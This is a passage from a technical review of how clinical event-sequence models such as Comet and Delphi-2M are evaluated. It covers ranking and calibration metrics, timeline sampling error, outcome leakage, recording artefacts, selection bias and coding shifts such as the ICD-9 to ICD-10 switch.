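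Comet also won all 18 tasks that involved telling similar diseases apart, often by a wide margin. For pancreatic cancer, the AUROC was 0.818 against 0.481. These wins deserve less weight because the test patients all had some disease of the liver, bile ducts or pancreas (or, in half the tasks, a rheumatic disease), whereas the specialised models had been trained to pick out each disease from a much wider pool of patients. Waxler and colleagues defend the wider pool as closer to real use. But an AUROC of 0.481 is no better than guessing, and a model trained to separate pancreatic cancer from gallbladder inflammation would have been a stronger baseline.

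Comet did better on first diagnoses when scored by PR-AUC, beating the specialised models for all six diseases, including the five where it lost on AUROC. PR-AUC is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient, so it gives more weight to the patients at the top of the ranking. For a first heart attack, Comet's AUROC was 0.801 against 0.852, but its PR-AUC was 0.092 against 0.063. Apparently Comet was better at finding the few patients at highest risk and worse at ordering the many at low risk. A hospital with room for fifty patients in a prevention clinic would care mostly about finding those at highest risk.

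Comet trailed by 0.007 to 0.046 in AUROC on all eight outcomes for patients with hyperlipidaemia (high blood lipids) whose lipid treatment had just changed. Waxler and colleagues say the reasons "remain unclear" and leave them to future work.

Comet's weakness probably has more to do with predicting heart attacks and strokes than with patients on lipid drugs. All eight outcomes tested in those patients concern the heart and arteries, and Comet struggled with most of them in other patients too. Across all patient groups, it won one and tied one of the 15 tasks about heart attack, stroke or arterial disease in general. On the eight tasks about worsening kidney disease, in patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, it won seven and tied the other. This pattern doesn't explain the weakness, but an overseer could use it to decide which uses of Comet to test first.

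Calibration received less attention, although a doctor who is told that a patient's disease risk is 16% needs the calibration figure more than AUROC or PR-AUC. Waxler and colleagues report calibration for the number of visits in the coming year, where predicted and observed frequencies differed on average by at most about 5 percentage points. For disease risks, their tables give only AUROC and PR-AUC.

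### Error from counting timelines

Part of any shortfall in these results may come from estimating risk by counting events in a small number of timelines, rather than from the model itself. Comet's forecasts of visits used 25 timelines per patient. If a patient's true risk of an event is 2%, the chance that none of the 25 timelines contains it is 0.98^25, or about 60%. Even if the model is exactly right, about 60% of such patients will get an estimate of zero, and the rest will get at least 4% (1 in 25), twice their true risk.

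This noise also makes the ranking of patients less accurate. With 25 timelines each, a patient with a true risk of 6% gets a higher estimate than one with a true risk of 2% only 63% of the time. The two tie 25% of the time, most often at zero, and the order is wrong 12% of the time. If everyone who had the event had a true risk of 6% and everyone else had 2%, a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. Estimating each risk from 25 timelines would reduce that to about 0.75, with ties counted as half. Waxler and colleagues suspect that this may be part of the reason Comet did poorly on AUROC for first diagnoses.

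The standard error of an estimated risk is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true risk and n is the number of timelines, so quadrupling the timelines halves the error. Li and colleagues observed this in their intensive-care model, where going from 1 timeline per patient to 16 cut the sampling error to a quarter. Estimating a 2% risk with a standard error of half a percentage point takes almost 800 timelines.

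Few developers have the computing power for that. *CEHR-XGPT* drew 50 timelines per patient and, to save computing, tested a random 5,000 cases for each task. This is much less of a problem for averages over many patients. Twenty thousand patients with 25 timelines each make half a million timelines, so a hospital could plan its beds from simulations that are too noisy to guide the care of any one patient.

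*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) shows why counting outcomes in generated timelines fails when the outcome is rare. If an outcome affects 1 patient in 10,000, 100 timelines generated for a patient at ten times the average risk will contain no event about 90% of the time. The paper's remedy uses the probabilities that the model computes before drawing each token, including the probability that the token will be the outcome. Counting discards this information, though the outcome's probability may have risen several times in a timeline where it never occurred.

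Their first method, SCOPE, adds up these probabilities until the outcome occurs or the timeline ends, then averages the sums over all timelines. The second, REACH, prevents the program from drawing the outcome at all and computes the chance that it would otherwise have occurred at least once:

risk from one timeline = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the outcome's probability at the first simulated token, p₂ at the second, and so on. Suppose the outcome never occurs in a simulated timeline, but its probability is 1% at one token, 0.4% at another, 0.6% at a third and zero elsewhere. This timeline contributes a risk of 1.99%, whereas counting occurrences would give it a risk of zero.

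Solo and colleagues prove that, on average, both methods give the same answer as counting, and that REACH's estimates never vary more by chance than counting's do for the same number of timelines. SCOPE has no such guarantee, and its sum can exceed 1. In tests on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV and at the University of Chicago's hospitals, the two methods matched the accuracy of 100 counted timelines with typically 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer generated tokens. For severely raised blood sodium in MIMIC-IV, SCOPE needed 85 times fewer. Neither method saved any tokens on admission to intensive care in that data set, probably because earlier tokens usually indicate that doctors have decided to move the patient.

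Both methods need the outcome to be a single token. Comet uses up to three tokens for a diagnosis, and some of its outcomes count only if the code appears during an emergency visit, so someone would have to adapt the methods or the token list first.

Better counting doesn't correct errors in the model itself. In addition to making direct predictions, Li and colleagues simulated 16 two-week timelines for each of 670 patients entering intensive care. The simulated stays averaged 2.9 days, close to the real average of 2.8. But 44.2% of the simulated patients started breathing support, compared with 29.7% of the real ones, and simulated periods of support that had a recorded end lasted about half as long as real ones. The same model's direct predictions of death in hospital had an AUROC of 0.937. An overseer who plans to use the timelines therefore has to score the timelines themselves, separately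 for each kind of event.

### Outcome leakage

A high score can also come from a badly designed test. Outcome leakage means that the inputs already reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a man enters intensive care on Monday and dies on Saturday. On Friday, his doctors and family agree to stop trying to prolong his life, and the doctors order comfort care, which treats only pain and distress. A model given his record up to Saturday morning will predict a very high risk of death. The prediction is correct but useless, because everyone at the bedside already knows he is dying. If the test set contains many such patients, the AUROC will be close to 1 even if the model can't give the hospital a useful warning on Tuesday.

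The model is right to link a comfort-care order with death, since death does tend to follow one, but the analyst cut the record in the wrong place. The usual remedy is a safe observation window, which starts at a fixed event such as admission and lasts equally long for everyone. The model receives only what happened inside the window, and only later outcomes count. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) uses a 48-hour window for intensive care, which lowered one AUROC on MIMIC-IV from 0.975 to 0.914. For outpatients, who may die years later, it uses a year of history to predict death within three years.

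The window has to run forward from admission. If an analyst took the record up to 24 hours before each death, the man's comfort-care order might still be in it, and the cutoff would depend on when he died. Even a forward window can leak the outcome, since some patients receive comfort-care orders on their first day, so the analyst should also check the window for these orders. The window also has to match the planned use, because results from a 48-hour window don't show how well a model would give warnings at admission.

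Timestamps in coded records can also mislead an evaluation. Because Comet's sequences put diagnoses at the start of the visit, an analyst who cuts a record in the middle of a visit can give the model a diagnosis that nobody had yet made. Waxler and colleagues avoided this when testing early diagnosis by never predicting from within the visit at which the disease was first recorded. When predicting the length of hospital stays, however, they gave every model the primary diagnosis along with the history up to admission. Hospitals often settle that diagnosis only at discharge, so the errors of about three days may be smaller than a hospital would see in practice, although the comparison between models remains fair.

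Choosing test patients by what happens to them later causes a related problem. To test forecasts of visits, Waxler and colleagues picked patients who had at least one visit more than a year after the starting date. This removes patients whose records simply stop, but it also removes everyone who died during the year, and a hospital making a real forecast can't know who those patients will be.

### What a good score leaves open

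All these scores are averages, so a model can score well overall and still predict badly for one group of patients. Suppose a model gives 10,000 patients a risk of 10% each, and 1,000 of them have the event. The model looks perfectly calibrated. But if the event happens to 9% of the 9,000 patients in one group and 19% of the 1,000 in another, the model has underestimated the second group's risk by almost half. Waxler and colleagues did not check Comet's accuracy or calibration within subgroups and list this as future work.

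Checking subgroups works for large groups, such as women over 70, but not for rare histories, because too few patients share them. If a hospital has ten patients with the same unusual combination of diseases and the model gives each a 20% risk, the hospital should expect two events. Seeing none would happen about 11% of the time even if the model were right, so ten patients are too few to test the prediction, though the model will still output a risk for the next one. Results on test patients from the same hospitals and years as the training data also don't show how well the model will predict at a new hospital or in a later year.

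A model that forecasts accurately can still be wrong about the effects of treatment. Doctors give strong drugs to very sick patients, so a drug order can correctly predict death even though the drug prevents some deaths. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) tested a small event model by comparing its simulated drug effects with established pharmacology. Of ten effects, four were in the right direction for the right reason, two reproduced an association caused by the circumstances in which doctors prescribe the drug, and four were wrong. Nine of the ten were statistically significant, including at least three of the wrong ones. A doctor who compares simulated futures with and without metformin has little reason to trust the difference, even if the model's AUROC is high.

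Old records can't show whether patients benefit when somebody acts on a score, because nobody acted on the scores. That takes an experiment. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a planned trial in primary care practices of UPMC, a health system centred on Pennsylvania. A model recalculates each eligible patient's risk of an opioid overdose every week and flags those above a set threshold. The researchers first ran it silently for four months to check its calibration and fairness. The trial randomly assigns whole practices to one of three arms to test whether prompts in the record software reduce overdoses. Even if the model ranks patients well, the prompts could fail to reduce overdoses if doctors dismiss them or have no good treatment to offer. If the prompts do work, they will prevent some of the overdoses the model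 predicted, and a later comparison with the records will count those predictions as false alarms.

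## What a diagnosis code records besides disease

All these scores compare predictions with codes that somebody entered. The invented patient has the code E11 because she felt tired, went to a clinic, saw a doctor who ordered a blood test, and had a result that the doctor thought worth coding. If any of these steps had not happened, she would still have had diabetes but no code. Money also affects what gets coded, since health services use the records for billing as well as for care. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* points out that the records were not designed for research.

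A missing code is even harder to interpret. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* reports that coded records rarely show that someone looked for a disease and did not find it. A healthy patient therefore looks the same as one nobody examined. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* lists a Dutch comparison in which GPs' records identified only 16.5% of the patients whom a structured interview found to have an anxiety disorder.

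This can cause problems in an event model's labels, in its inputs and in the choice of patients. A label is the answer that developers train or score a model on, and it is late if the invented patient had diabetes for five years before anyone coded it. A recording artefact is a pattern that comes from how people keep records rather than from patients' health. In UK Biobank, for instance, many self-reported diagnoses are dated 1 July, apparently a stand-in for an unknown day. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) reports a component inside an event model that responds to that date.

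Selection means that people enter the data for reasons connected with their health. Comet's minimum of two face-to-face visits, for example, leaves out people who rarely see a doctor. Rules like this tend to over-represent sick people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 10,000 anaesthesia patients, those with severe disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

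### How late the codes are

To measure the delay, researchers need blood tests that no doctor chose to order. UK Biobank has them because it took blood from its volunteers when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not they seemed ill. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) used the results for 186,449 participants with linked GP records. They identified everyone whose result was in the range for diabetes, chronic kidney disease or anaemia, and followed those with no earlier diagnosis or treatment for a median of 7.3 years.

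| Result at enrolment in the range for | No earlier record | Of these, recorded within five years | Fewer cases found by a model trained on codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

A lack of testing explains only part of the delay. When a GP's own test later gave an abnormal result, 81% of the diabetes group had the condition recorded within a year, but only 37% of the kidney group and 38% of the anaemia group did. Some of the missing codes may reflect sound judgement, since one borderline value does not establish a disease. When UK Biobank tested some participants again a few years later, only 26% of those with anaemia that was still unrecorded were still in the anaemic range. But even among people whose haemoglobin had been at least 2 g/dL below the threshold, little more than half had the condition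 recorded within five years.

The last column of the table shows how much less effective this makes a model meant to find undiagnosed patients. Jeong and colleagues trained decision-tree models on identical inputs, some to predict whether a participant already had a record of the condition and others to predict the blood result itself. They then used each model to select 10% of the participants without a record of the condition for testing. Finding one case of anaemia took 15 tests with the model trained on records and 11 with the model trained on blood results, while random selection would have taken 33.

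For diabetes, the entire gap came from non-white participants. The model trained on blood results selected 74% of those without a record and found 89% of their cases, while the model trained on records selected 26% and found 32%. The benefit is less certain than it appears, because only about 3% of the non-white participants selected had a result in the diabetes range, and the blood marker may be higher in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar.

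An event model learns to predict future codes, so the version in this experiment that most resembles one was trained to predict a new record within five years. For diabetes, which doctors usually record quickly, it did as well as the model trained on blood results, but for anaemia it closed little of the gap. When Jeong and colleagues compared four anaemia models, it ranked first against later diagnoses and last against haemoglobin at enrolment. An evaluator who had only the later records would have chosen the worst of the four for finding undiagnosed anaemia.

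### How Delphi-2M learned where its data came from

Delphi-2M, the small model of more than 1,000 diseases, performs well on the usual measures. Shmatko and colleagues tested it on 100,639 UK Biobank participants held out of training. Within groups of the same age and sex, its AUROC for the next diagnosis averaged 0.76, and it did better than chance on 97% of diagnoses. For diagnoses ten years ahead, the average was 0.70. Predicted rates closely matched observed ones. The model predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as standard risk scores did, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test.

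UK Biobank assembles its diagnoses from volunteers' reports, GP records, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries. Some of these sources are missing for some participants or years. Delphi-2M isn't told which source a diagnosis came from, but it can often infer the source, because GP records and volunteers' reports contain mostly common complaints, while heart attacks and septicaemia (sepsis) come mainly from hospital records. A code typical of hospital records is therefore a sign that the data include this person's hospital records and that other hospital codes may follow.

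For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. Hospitals supply 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicted eight times the rate of septicaemia for people with any other hospital data.

Some of that difference must be real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker than people who have not. But gaps in the data could produce a difference as large even if the groups were equally healthy. Suppose two equally healthy groups of 10,000 people each have 100 cases of septicaemia, but the data include hospital records for only one group. If 93% of cases appear only in hospital records, the data will show 100 cases in one group and 7 in the other, a ratio of about 14. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of the associations may reflect real paths through care,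 but conclude that others are artefacts of incomplete data. A patient whose hospital stays are missing from the record could therefore get a reassuringly low estimate of risk for no medical reason.

The same model, without retraining, made predictions for 1.93 million Danes. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a matching test on later UK Biobank data, and the diseases that were easy to predict in one country were mostly easy in the other. This is good evidence that Delphi-2M learned a lot about disease. The Danish diagnoses came from a national register of hospital admissions, so gaps between GP and hospital records can't have produced the 0.67. The Danish data also lacked smoking, alcohol and weight, which may explain some of the small drop. But the average covers almost 800 diagnoses and does not measure calibration, so septicaemia estimates could be several times too high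 or too low without much effect on it.

Delphi-2M's developers warn against reading its associations as causes, call its predictions for people over 80 unreliable, and suggest that such models may usefully supplement current diagnostic methods rather than replace them. *AI model predicts disease risks decades in advance*, a press release from DKFZ, the German cancer research centre that helped build Delphi-2M, states that the model is not yet ready for clinical use.

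### People missing from the data

UK Biobank recruited most of its volunteers between the ages of 40 and 70. Volunteers had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment, and mortality jumps from zero on the day a person joins. Staff recorded smoking, alcohol and weight on the same day, so a network could easily have learned that having these entries in a record raises the risk of death. Shmatko and colleagues prevented this by moving the entries at random, up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later, but they say this probably also weakens the real effects of smoking and weight. The volunteers are also wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population.

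When a model's training patients differ from the people it will serve, an evaluator would like to know how much worse it could do on the latter. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, derive a limit that doesn't require complete data on the wider population:

average loss in the population ≤ average over the training patients of (w × φ × loss)

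The weight w corrects for known reasons for selection, such as age. It is the share of similar people in the population divided by their share in the data. The factor φ allows for reasons whose full distribution in the population is unknown, such as disability. It is the frequency of a patient's inputs and outcome in the subgroup where they are most common, divided by their frequency overall, so it is never below 1.

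Suppose people over 75 make up 20% of the training data and 40% of the population, and the model's loss is 0.6 for them and 0.3 for everyone else. The average loss is 0.36 in the data and 0.42 after weighting by age. If φ is 1.2 for every patient, the limit is about 0.50.

Liu and colleagues tested this on All of Us, a large American research programme, by removing participants to imitate how people are selected into health records. The true loss stayed within the limit in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the best alternative. They also treated MIMIC-IV, the data from one Boston hospital, as the training set and All of Us as the population. The limit came close to the true loss for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. They advise a hospital to delay using a model if the limit is high and earlier studies also suggest problems.

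This method would need a lot of work to suit an event model. It requires the mean and variance of every variable in the wider population, and Liu and colleagues designed it mainly for a small number of categories, not histories of thousands of tokens. It also assumes that every kind of person in the population had some chance of entering the data. People who died before UK Biobank began recruiting had no chance, and no weighting of the survivors can represent them. If the outcome is a diagnosis code, the limit applies to errors in predicting the code, however late the code is recorded.

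### Why a good score does not rule out an artefact

Testing on held-out patients from the same source does not expose an artefact, because their records have the same gaps. In the septicaemia example, everyone has the same risk, so a model that predicted the true risk would give everyone the same prediction and have an AUROC of 0.5. A model that used only whether a patient's hospital records were in the data would have an AUROC of about 0.72. It would keep that advantage even on a million held-out patients, because the test labels are also missing for patients without hospital records. Training on such data favours the artefact for the same reason.

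Calibration would also look good, since the recorded rates are 1% and 0.07%. An evaluator needs data with a different pattern of recording, like the Danish register, or a measurement that doesn't depend on recording, like the blood tests at enrolment.

A pattern that predicts well can be useful even if it doesn't come from the disease itself. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered at all was associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years. For 118 of 174 tests, the hour, weekday and frequency of the orders predicted survival better than the results did. A test ordered at three in the morning usually means that someone was worried, and a model that ignored the time would lose that information. The paper argues that researchers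 can learn from such patterns if they model them explicitly.

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, shows how a model can benefit from knowing which patients were tested, and how that benefit can disappear. He simulated 20,000 patients whose outcome depended on a test result and on a factor that was never recorded. Doctors tested about half of the patients, choosing them based on both. A model that used the available results and a flag for untested patients had an AUROC of 0.699, higher than the 0.663 of a model with everyone's result, because the flag reflected some of the unrecorded information. When testing became random, the first model's AUROC fell to 0.541. When doctors tested everyone, it ranked patients as well as the model built on complete results, but its predicted risks were on average about 10 percentage points too high.

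So the manager's reply holds if doctors keep testing and coding as they did in the training data, and if the hospital wants to forecast what will appear in its records, such as next month's admissions. Recording can change for many reasons, including the model itself. Groenwold argues that once doctors know that ordering a test raises a patient's score, they may order it differently. He thinks this is less likely when the model runs inside the record software and doctors don't see its inputs, which is roughly Epic's plan for Curiosity.

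The reply fails if the goal is to find disease nobody has noticed, because a model that relies on doctors' suspicions is of little use before they suspect anything. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that one sepsis model's AUROC was 0.87 over whole hospital stays, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 before doctors had ordered any tests or treatment for it.

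It fails for Delphi-2M's artefact too, but for a different reason. Unlike an order at three in the morning, a gap in UK Biobank's hospital data carries no information about the patient, only about UK Biobank. A hospital with complete records would gain nothing from what the model learned from such gaps, and might get worse estimates because of it.

### Spotting a bad premise

A person checking a language model can often catch a bad premise by reading the prompt. Shmatko and colleagues compared Delphi-2M with Llama 3.1, a general language model, by giving Llama each patient's age, sex, habits and diagnosis codes in a written prompt. The prompt they published contains an example about a 54-year-old woman, followed by a question about a 64-year-old man. Both have the same five diagnoses, including cholera and brain cancer. A reader who looked up the codes would ask whether the list was a placeholder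 or a mistake.

Delphi-2M's premise that a person with no hospital codes is unlikely to get septicaemia does not appear in any patient's record, and every code in the record can be correct. A doctor's letter might include a note that the hospital records were unavailable, and a reader could then question a confident answer based on the letter, but a sequence of codes has no place for such a note. A language model given only the codes would also lack this information, and its training text may contain artefacts that no reader would notice either. Shmatko and colleagues found the artefact in Delphi-2M by comparing predictions across thousands of people, using UK Biobank's field for the source of each diagnosis. If a developer discards that field when preparing the data, an outside evaluator can't repeat the comparison.

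## When the data change after training

Delphi-2M learned an artefact that was already in its training data. A model trained on sound data can also go wrong later if the data it meets in use differ from the data it learned from, a problem called dataset shift. This can happen when a laboratory buys a new analyser, a government replaces the national code book, or a hospital installs a model trained on patients in a distant region. Dataset shift affects language models too, but an event model also depends on code books and laboratory scales that other people can change without telling its developer.

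### Four kinds of change

Let x stand for the tokens in a patient's history and y for the outcome, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. P(x, y) is the frequency of each combination of history and outcome. A dataset shift has occurred when

P(x, y) in training ≠ P(x, y) in use

This frequency is a product of two factors, and there are two ways to write it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

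P(y|x) is the share of patients with history x who have the outcome. P(x|y) is how common that history is among patients who have the outcome, or among those who don't. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift by whether P(x), P(y) or P(y|x) changes. The table gives a strict version of each, in which another quantity stays fixed, and adds a fourth kind that arises with codes.

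| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of histories | The risk that goes with each history | A hospital admits more people from nursing homes |
| Prior shift | P(y), the frequency of the outcome | The mix of histories within each outcome group | A disease becomes rarer, but the people who get it look the same as before |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the risk that goes with each history | The mix of histories | A new drug halves the deaths from a disease |
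| Coding shift | The rule that turns an event into a token | The patients, their care and their outcomes | American hospitals move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 |

In a coding shift, g changes in x = g(e), where e is what happened to the patient and g is the procedure staff and software use to turn it into a token. This changes P(x) and often P(y|x), so coding shift overlaps with the other headings, but classing it under them would hide the cause. Suppose an old code covers 900 patients with a mild form of a disease, of whom 2% die, and 100 with a severe form, of whom 30% die. A patient with this code has a 4.8% risk of death. If a revised code book gives the severe form its own code, the risk for the old code immediately drops to 2%, although just as many patients die as before. This looks like a concept shift in the data, but medicine hasn't changed, and a better translation table would help the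 model more than data from new patients.

### Correcting for a rarer outcome

A prior shift has an exact correction. Suppose a model learned from patients of whom 10% had the outcome, and a hospital uses it where only 2% do. The model gives a patient a 30% risk. If the mix of histories within each outcome group is unchanged, her history is as strong a piece of evidence as it was before, and only the starting point has moved. The calculation uses odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p:

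new odds = predicted odds × (odds of the outcome in use ÷ odds of the outcome in training)

The predicted odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429. The odds of the outcome were 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111 in training and are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204 in use.

new odds = 0.429 × (0.0204 ÷ 0.111) = 0.0787

new risk = 0.0787 ÷ 1.0787 = 7.3%

Without the correction, the model overstates her risk about fourfold. Like other errors of calibration, this one doesn't show up in AUROC.

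The same drop from 10% to 2% can also come from a covariate shift, and then the correction does harm. The model might see just two types of patient, frail ones with a 30% risk and fit ones with a 1% risk. If 31% of the training patients were frail, 10% of the whole training group had the outcome. At a clinic where only 3.4% of patients are frail, 2% of all patients would have the outcome, but a frail patient's risk would still be 30%. The correction would cut it to 7.3%, a serious underestimate.

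An analyst can tell the two kinds of shift apart by comparing the average predicted risk with the observed frequency. In the clinic with few frail patients, both are 2%. Under the prior shift, about a quarter of the patients would still appear frail in the model's input data, and the predictions would average 8.4% even though only 2% of patients have the outcome. Real shifts are usually mixtures, so this comparison will rarely separate them so clearly.

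When an event model generates simulated timelines, correcting the final figure leaves the errors in the timelines. If the model predicts too many strokes, an analyst can scale down the share of timelines that contain one, but the timelines will still include too many strokes, along with the scans, drugs and rehabilitation visits that follow them. A hospital that uses these timelines to plan its beds will plan too many.

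### When the code book changes

American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, which raised the number of available diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, report that 27% of the old codes have convoluted translations and 3% have none. They used insurance claims from 1.2 million people with coronary artery disease, translated every old code with the official table and kept only the first three characters. They trained a network on patients up to the end of 2013 and measured how well it predicted heart failure and stroke in each later month.

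AUROC drifted down slowly, then fell fast between October and December 2015. Some codes, including the one for chronic ischaemic heart disease, became about twice as common after the switch, an increase that no real change in disease rates could explain. The diagnoses that the network had to predict came from the same claims, so part of the fall may be due to changes in the labels used to score it. Lee and colleagues tried to correct for the switch by giving more weight to earlier patients whose codes resembled those recorded in the first three months after it. This helped only a little. For heart failure, it raised PR-AUC by between 0.002 and 0.018 on four kinds of network.

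Grouping codes into broader categories is another common remedy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* mentions an earlier attempt to keep a model working after a change of record-keeping system by grouping inputs according to their underlying concepts. Fernández-Narro and colleagues tried an extreme version of this. They collapsed all the diagnosis and procedure codes in MIMIC-IV into a few dozen chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and trained a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict death in hospital. They then tested every model on every year.

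The models did best when the training year and the test year fell on the same side of the ICD-10 switch. Grouping codes into chapters had not removed the effect of the switch, because the new code book moved some conditions and procedures between chapters. This is cleaner evidence than the claims data, because deaths don't depend on a code book and their frequency was stable throughout. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call some of the changes a genuine concept shift, since certain chapters became more or less closely linked to death. But those links could equally have changed because patients moved between codes, with no change in anyone's risk, as in the example of the mild and severe disease.

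They also argue that the break in the data could have given early warning of the break in performance. The evidence for this is weaker because it consists of only twelve yearly points. Both measures split those points into an early and a late group, but any two things that changed once in the middle of the decade would show the same association. The dates in MIMIC-IV are also uncertain by about a year, because its curators made them less precise to protect patients.

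A laboratory can cause a coding shift without introducing new codes. In the Toronto experiment on token design, Guo and colleagues used the training data to set the boundaries of the ten bins for each test, and those boundaries then stay fixed. The invented patient's haemoglobin A1c test has two common units, and a reading of 6.5% in one is 48 in the other. If her laboratory changed units and nobody converted the results, every patient, healthy or not, would land in bin 10. A new analyser that reads 3% higher would do less damage, because only patients near a boundary would change bins, but the shift would be much harder to spot.

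### Codes that disappear

A code introduced after training has no token, so the developer of an event model has to decide in advance what the software should do with it. The simplest choice is to skip the code, but the remaining tokens then form a history that looks complete even though an event is missing.

A model trained on records up to 2019 was not trained on U07.1, the code hospitals began using for COVID-19 in 2020. If the software skips the code, the model receives a patient's admission, chest scan and drugs, but no diagnosis to connect them. It still returns a risk estimate, without an error message. An "unknown" token would at least mark the gap, but the same token would stand for a new virus and a new type of hip implant.

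A language model trained in 2019 would have seen nothing about COVID-19 either. But a doctor's note would say that a new coronavirus had caused pneumonia in both lungs, and the model could work from "coronavirus" and "pneumonia". Given only the code "U07.1", it would do little better than the event model. The language model's advantage comes from the surrounding words and from new medical terms that reuse old ones.

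New codes sometimes reuse parts of old ones, which can help a model that splits codes into parts, as Comet does. If a future code book added a subcode of E11 for diabetes in remission, such a model would still recognise E11. It might interpret the record as showing active diabetes, which would be wrong but closer to the truth than ignoring the code. A hospital can protect itself with little effort by counting the codes that the software fails to translate each week in each department.

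### Moving to another hospital

Guo and colleagues did make that count when they took their models from Toronto to Boston. They had trained eight versions of one network on the records of 2 million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), one for each combination of three choices: merged or separate tokens, age in days or time tokens, and records with or without the stages of hospital work, such as ordering a blood test and taking the sample.

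The researchers compared the eight versions on 74 prediction tasks at SickKids. They then froze the networks, applied them to adult records in MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset, and trained only a simple classifier on those records for each of 13 tasks. The table shows the average gain in AUROC from each choice.

| Choice | SickKids tasks improved | Gain at SickKids | Gain in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
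| Merged tokens | 73 of 74 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Age in days instead of time tokens | 71 of 74 | 0.007 | 0.002 (could be chance) |
| Stages of hospital work | 64 of 74 | 0.007 | Less than 0.001 |

Only merged tokens kept their advantage. A high glucose reading means much the same in both cities, whereas the sequence of orders, samples and reports depends on how each hospital runs its wards. The age positions probably failed because the network was working with positions that were rare in its training data. The typical patient in these tasks was 7 years old in Toronto and 54 in Boston. Events for a 54-year-old are near position 20,000, while those for an 18-year-old are near 6,600.

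The SickKids token lists had no match for 69.8% of the codes in MIMIC-IV. Even so, the best transferred version had an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for the best version trained from scratch on MIMIC-IV. Ten of the 13 tasks concerned ordinary laboratory values such as sodium and glucose, and the local classifier could learn to use the remaining codes. This result is encouraging for transfer but rather alarming for oversight, because someone who saw only the 0.815 would not guess that most of the codes had no match.

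Developers can also translate the codes before training. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes EHR-FM, a family of event models trained on patient records from Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan's insurance system has hundreds of billing codes for paracetamol alone. Translation replaced 85,245 Taiwanese drug codes with 3,566 international ones, and reduced the total number of codes of all kinds from 114,652 to 24,773.

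Sun and colleagues first used official translation tables. For about 4,700 codes without an entry, they had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 propose the nearest American code and rate its own confidence, at a total cost of about $11. They discarded the proposals with low confidence, but kept 3,475 translations for roughly 3,500 procedure codes, so the filter can't have rejected many. They left codes that still had no translation unchanged. A wrong translation would be harder to find than a missing one, because it would appear in the record as a valid code for something that never happened.

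With the codes translated, EHR-FM transferred well. Sun and colleagues tested it on EHRSHOT, the benchmark of Stanford patients, where more than 20% of the codes had not matched before. For six new diagnoses, they trained on between 1 and 128 local patients with the disease and as many without. The smallest EHR-FM beat CLMBR at almost every number of examples, although CLMBR had learned from 2.57 million Stanford patients. CLMBR is not the hardest model to beat on these diagnoses, however, since simple counts also beat it in the comparison by Gao and colleagues.

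A separate experiment shows more directly that medical patterns learned in one country can help predict disease in another. Sun and colleagues trained four copies of a small EHR-FM to predict 11 diseases in Americans. The copies differed only in the records used for pretraining. The average AUROC was 0.884 without pretraining, 0.898 with Taiwanese records alone, 0.910 with a limited set of American records repeated many times, and 0.912 with a mixture of the two.

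ICD-10 codes also form a hierarchy that a model could use at a new hospital. S72, for instance, is a fracture of the femur, in the block for hip and thigh injuries. Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, gave two kinds of model this hierarchy and improved AUROC in 26 of 28 comparisons on MIMIC-IV. They then froze the models and trained only a new classifier on eICU, to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care during the same hospital stay.

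One of the two kinds stored the code families as a network of links between related diagnoses. In six of its seven variants the families still helped at the new hospitals, but at best they raised the AUROC only from 0.565 to 0.587. The other kind added the families to each token, and only the broadest grouping still helped. Thukral and colleagues suggest that broad families are less affected by local coding habits. That is plausible, but with scores this close to guessing, the experiment mainly shows that diagnosis codes alone are weak predictors of who will return to intensive care.

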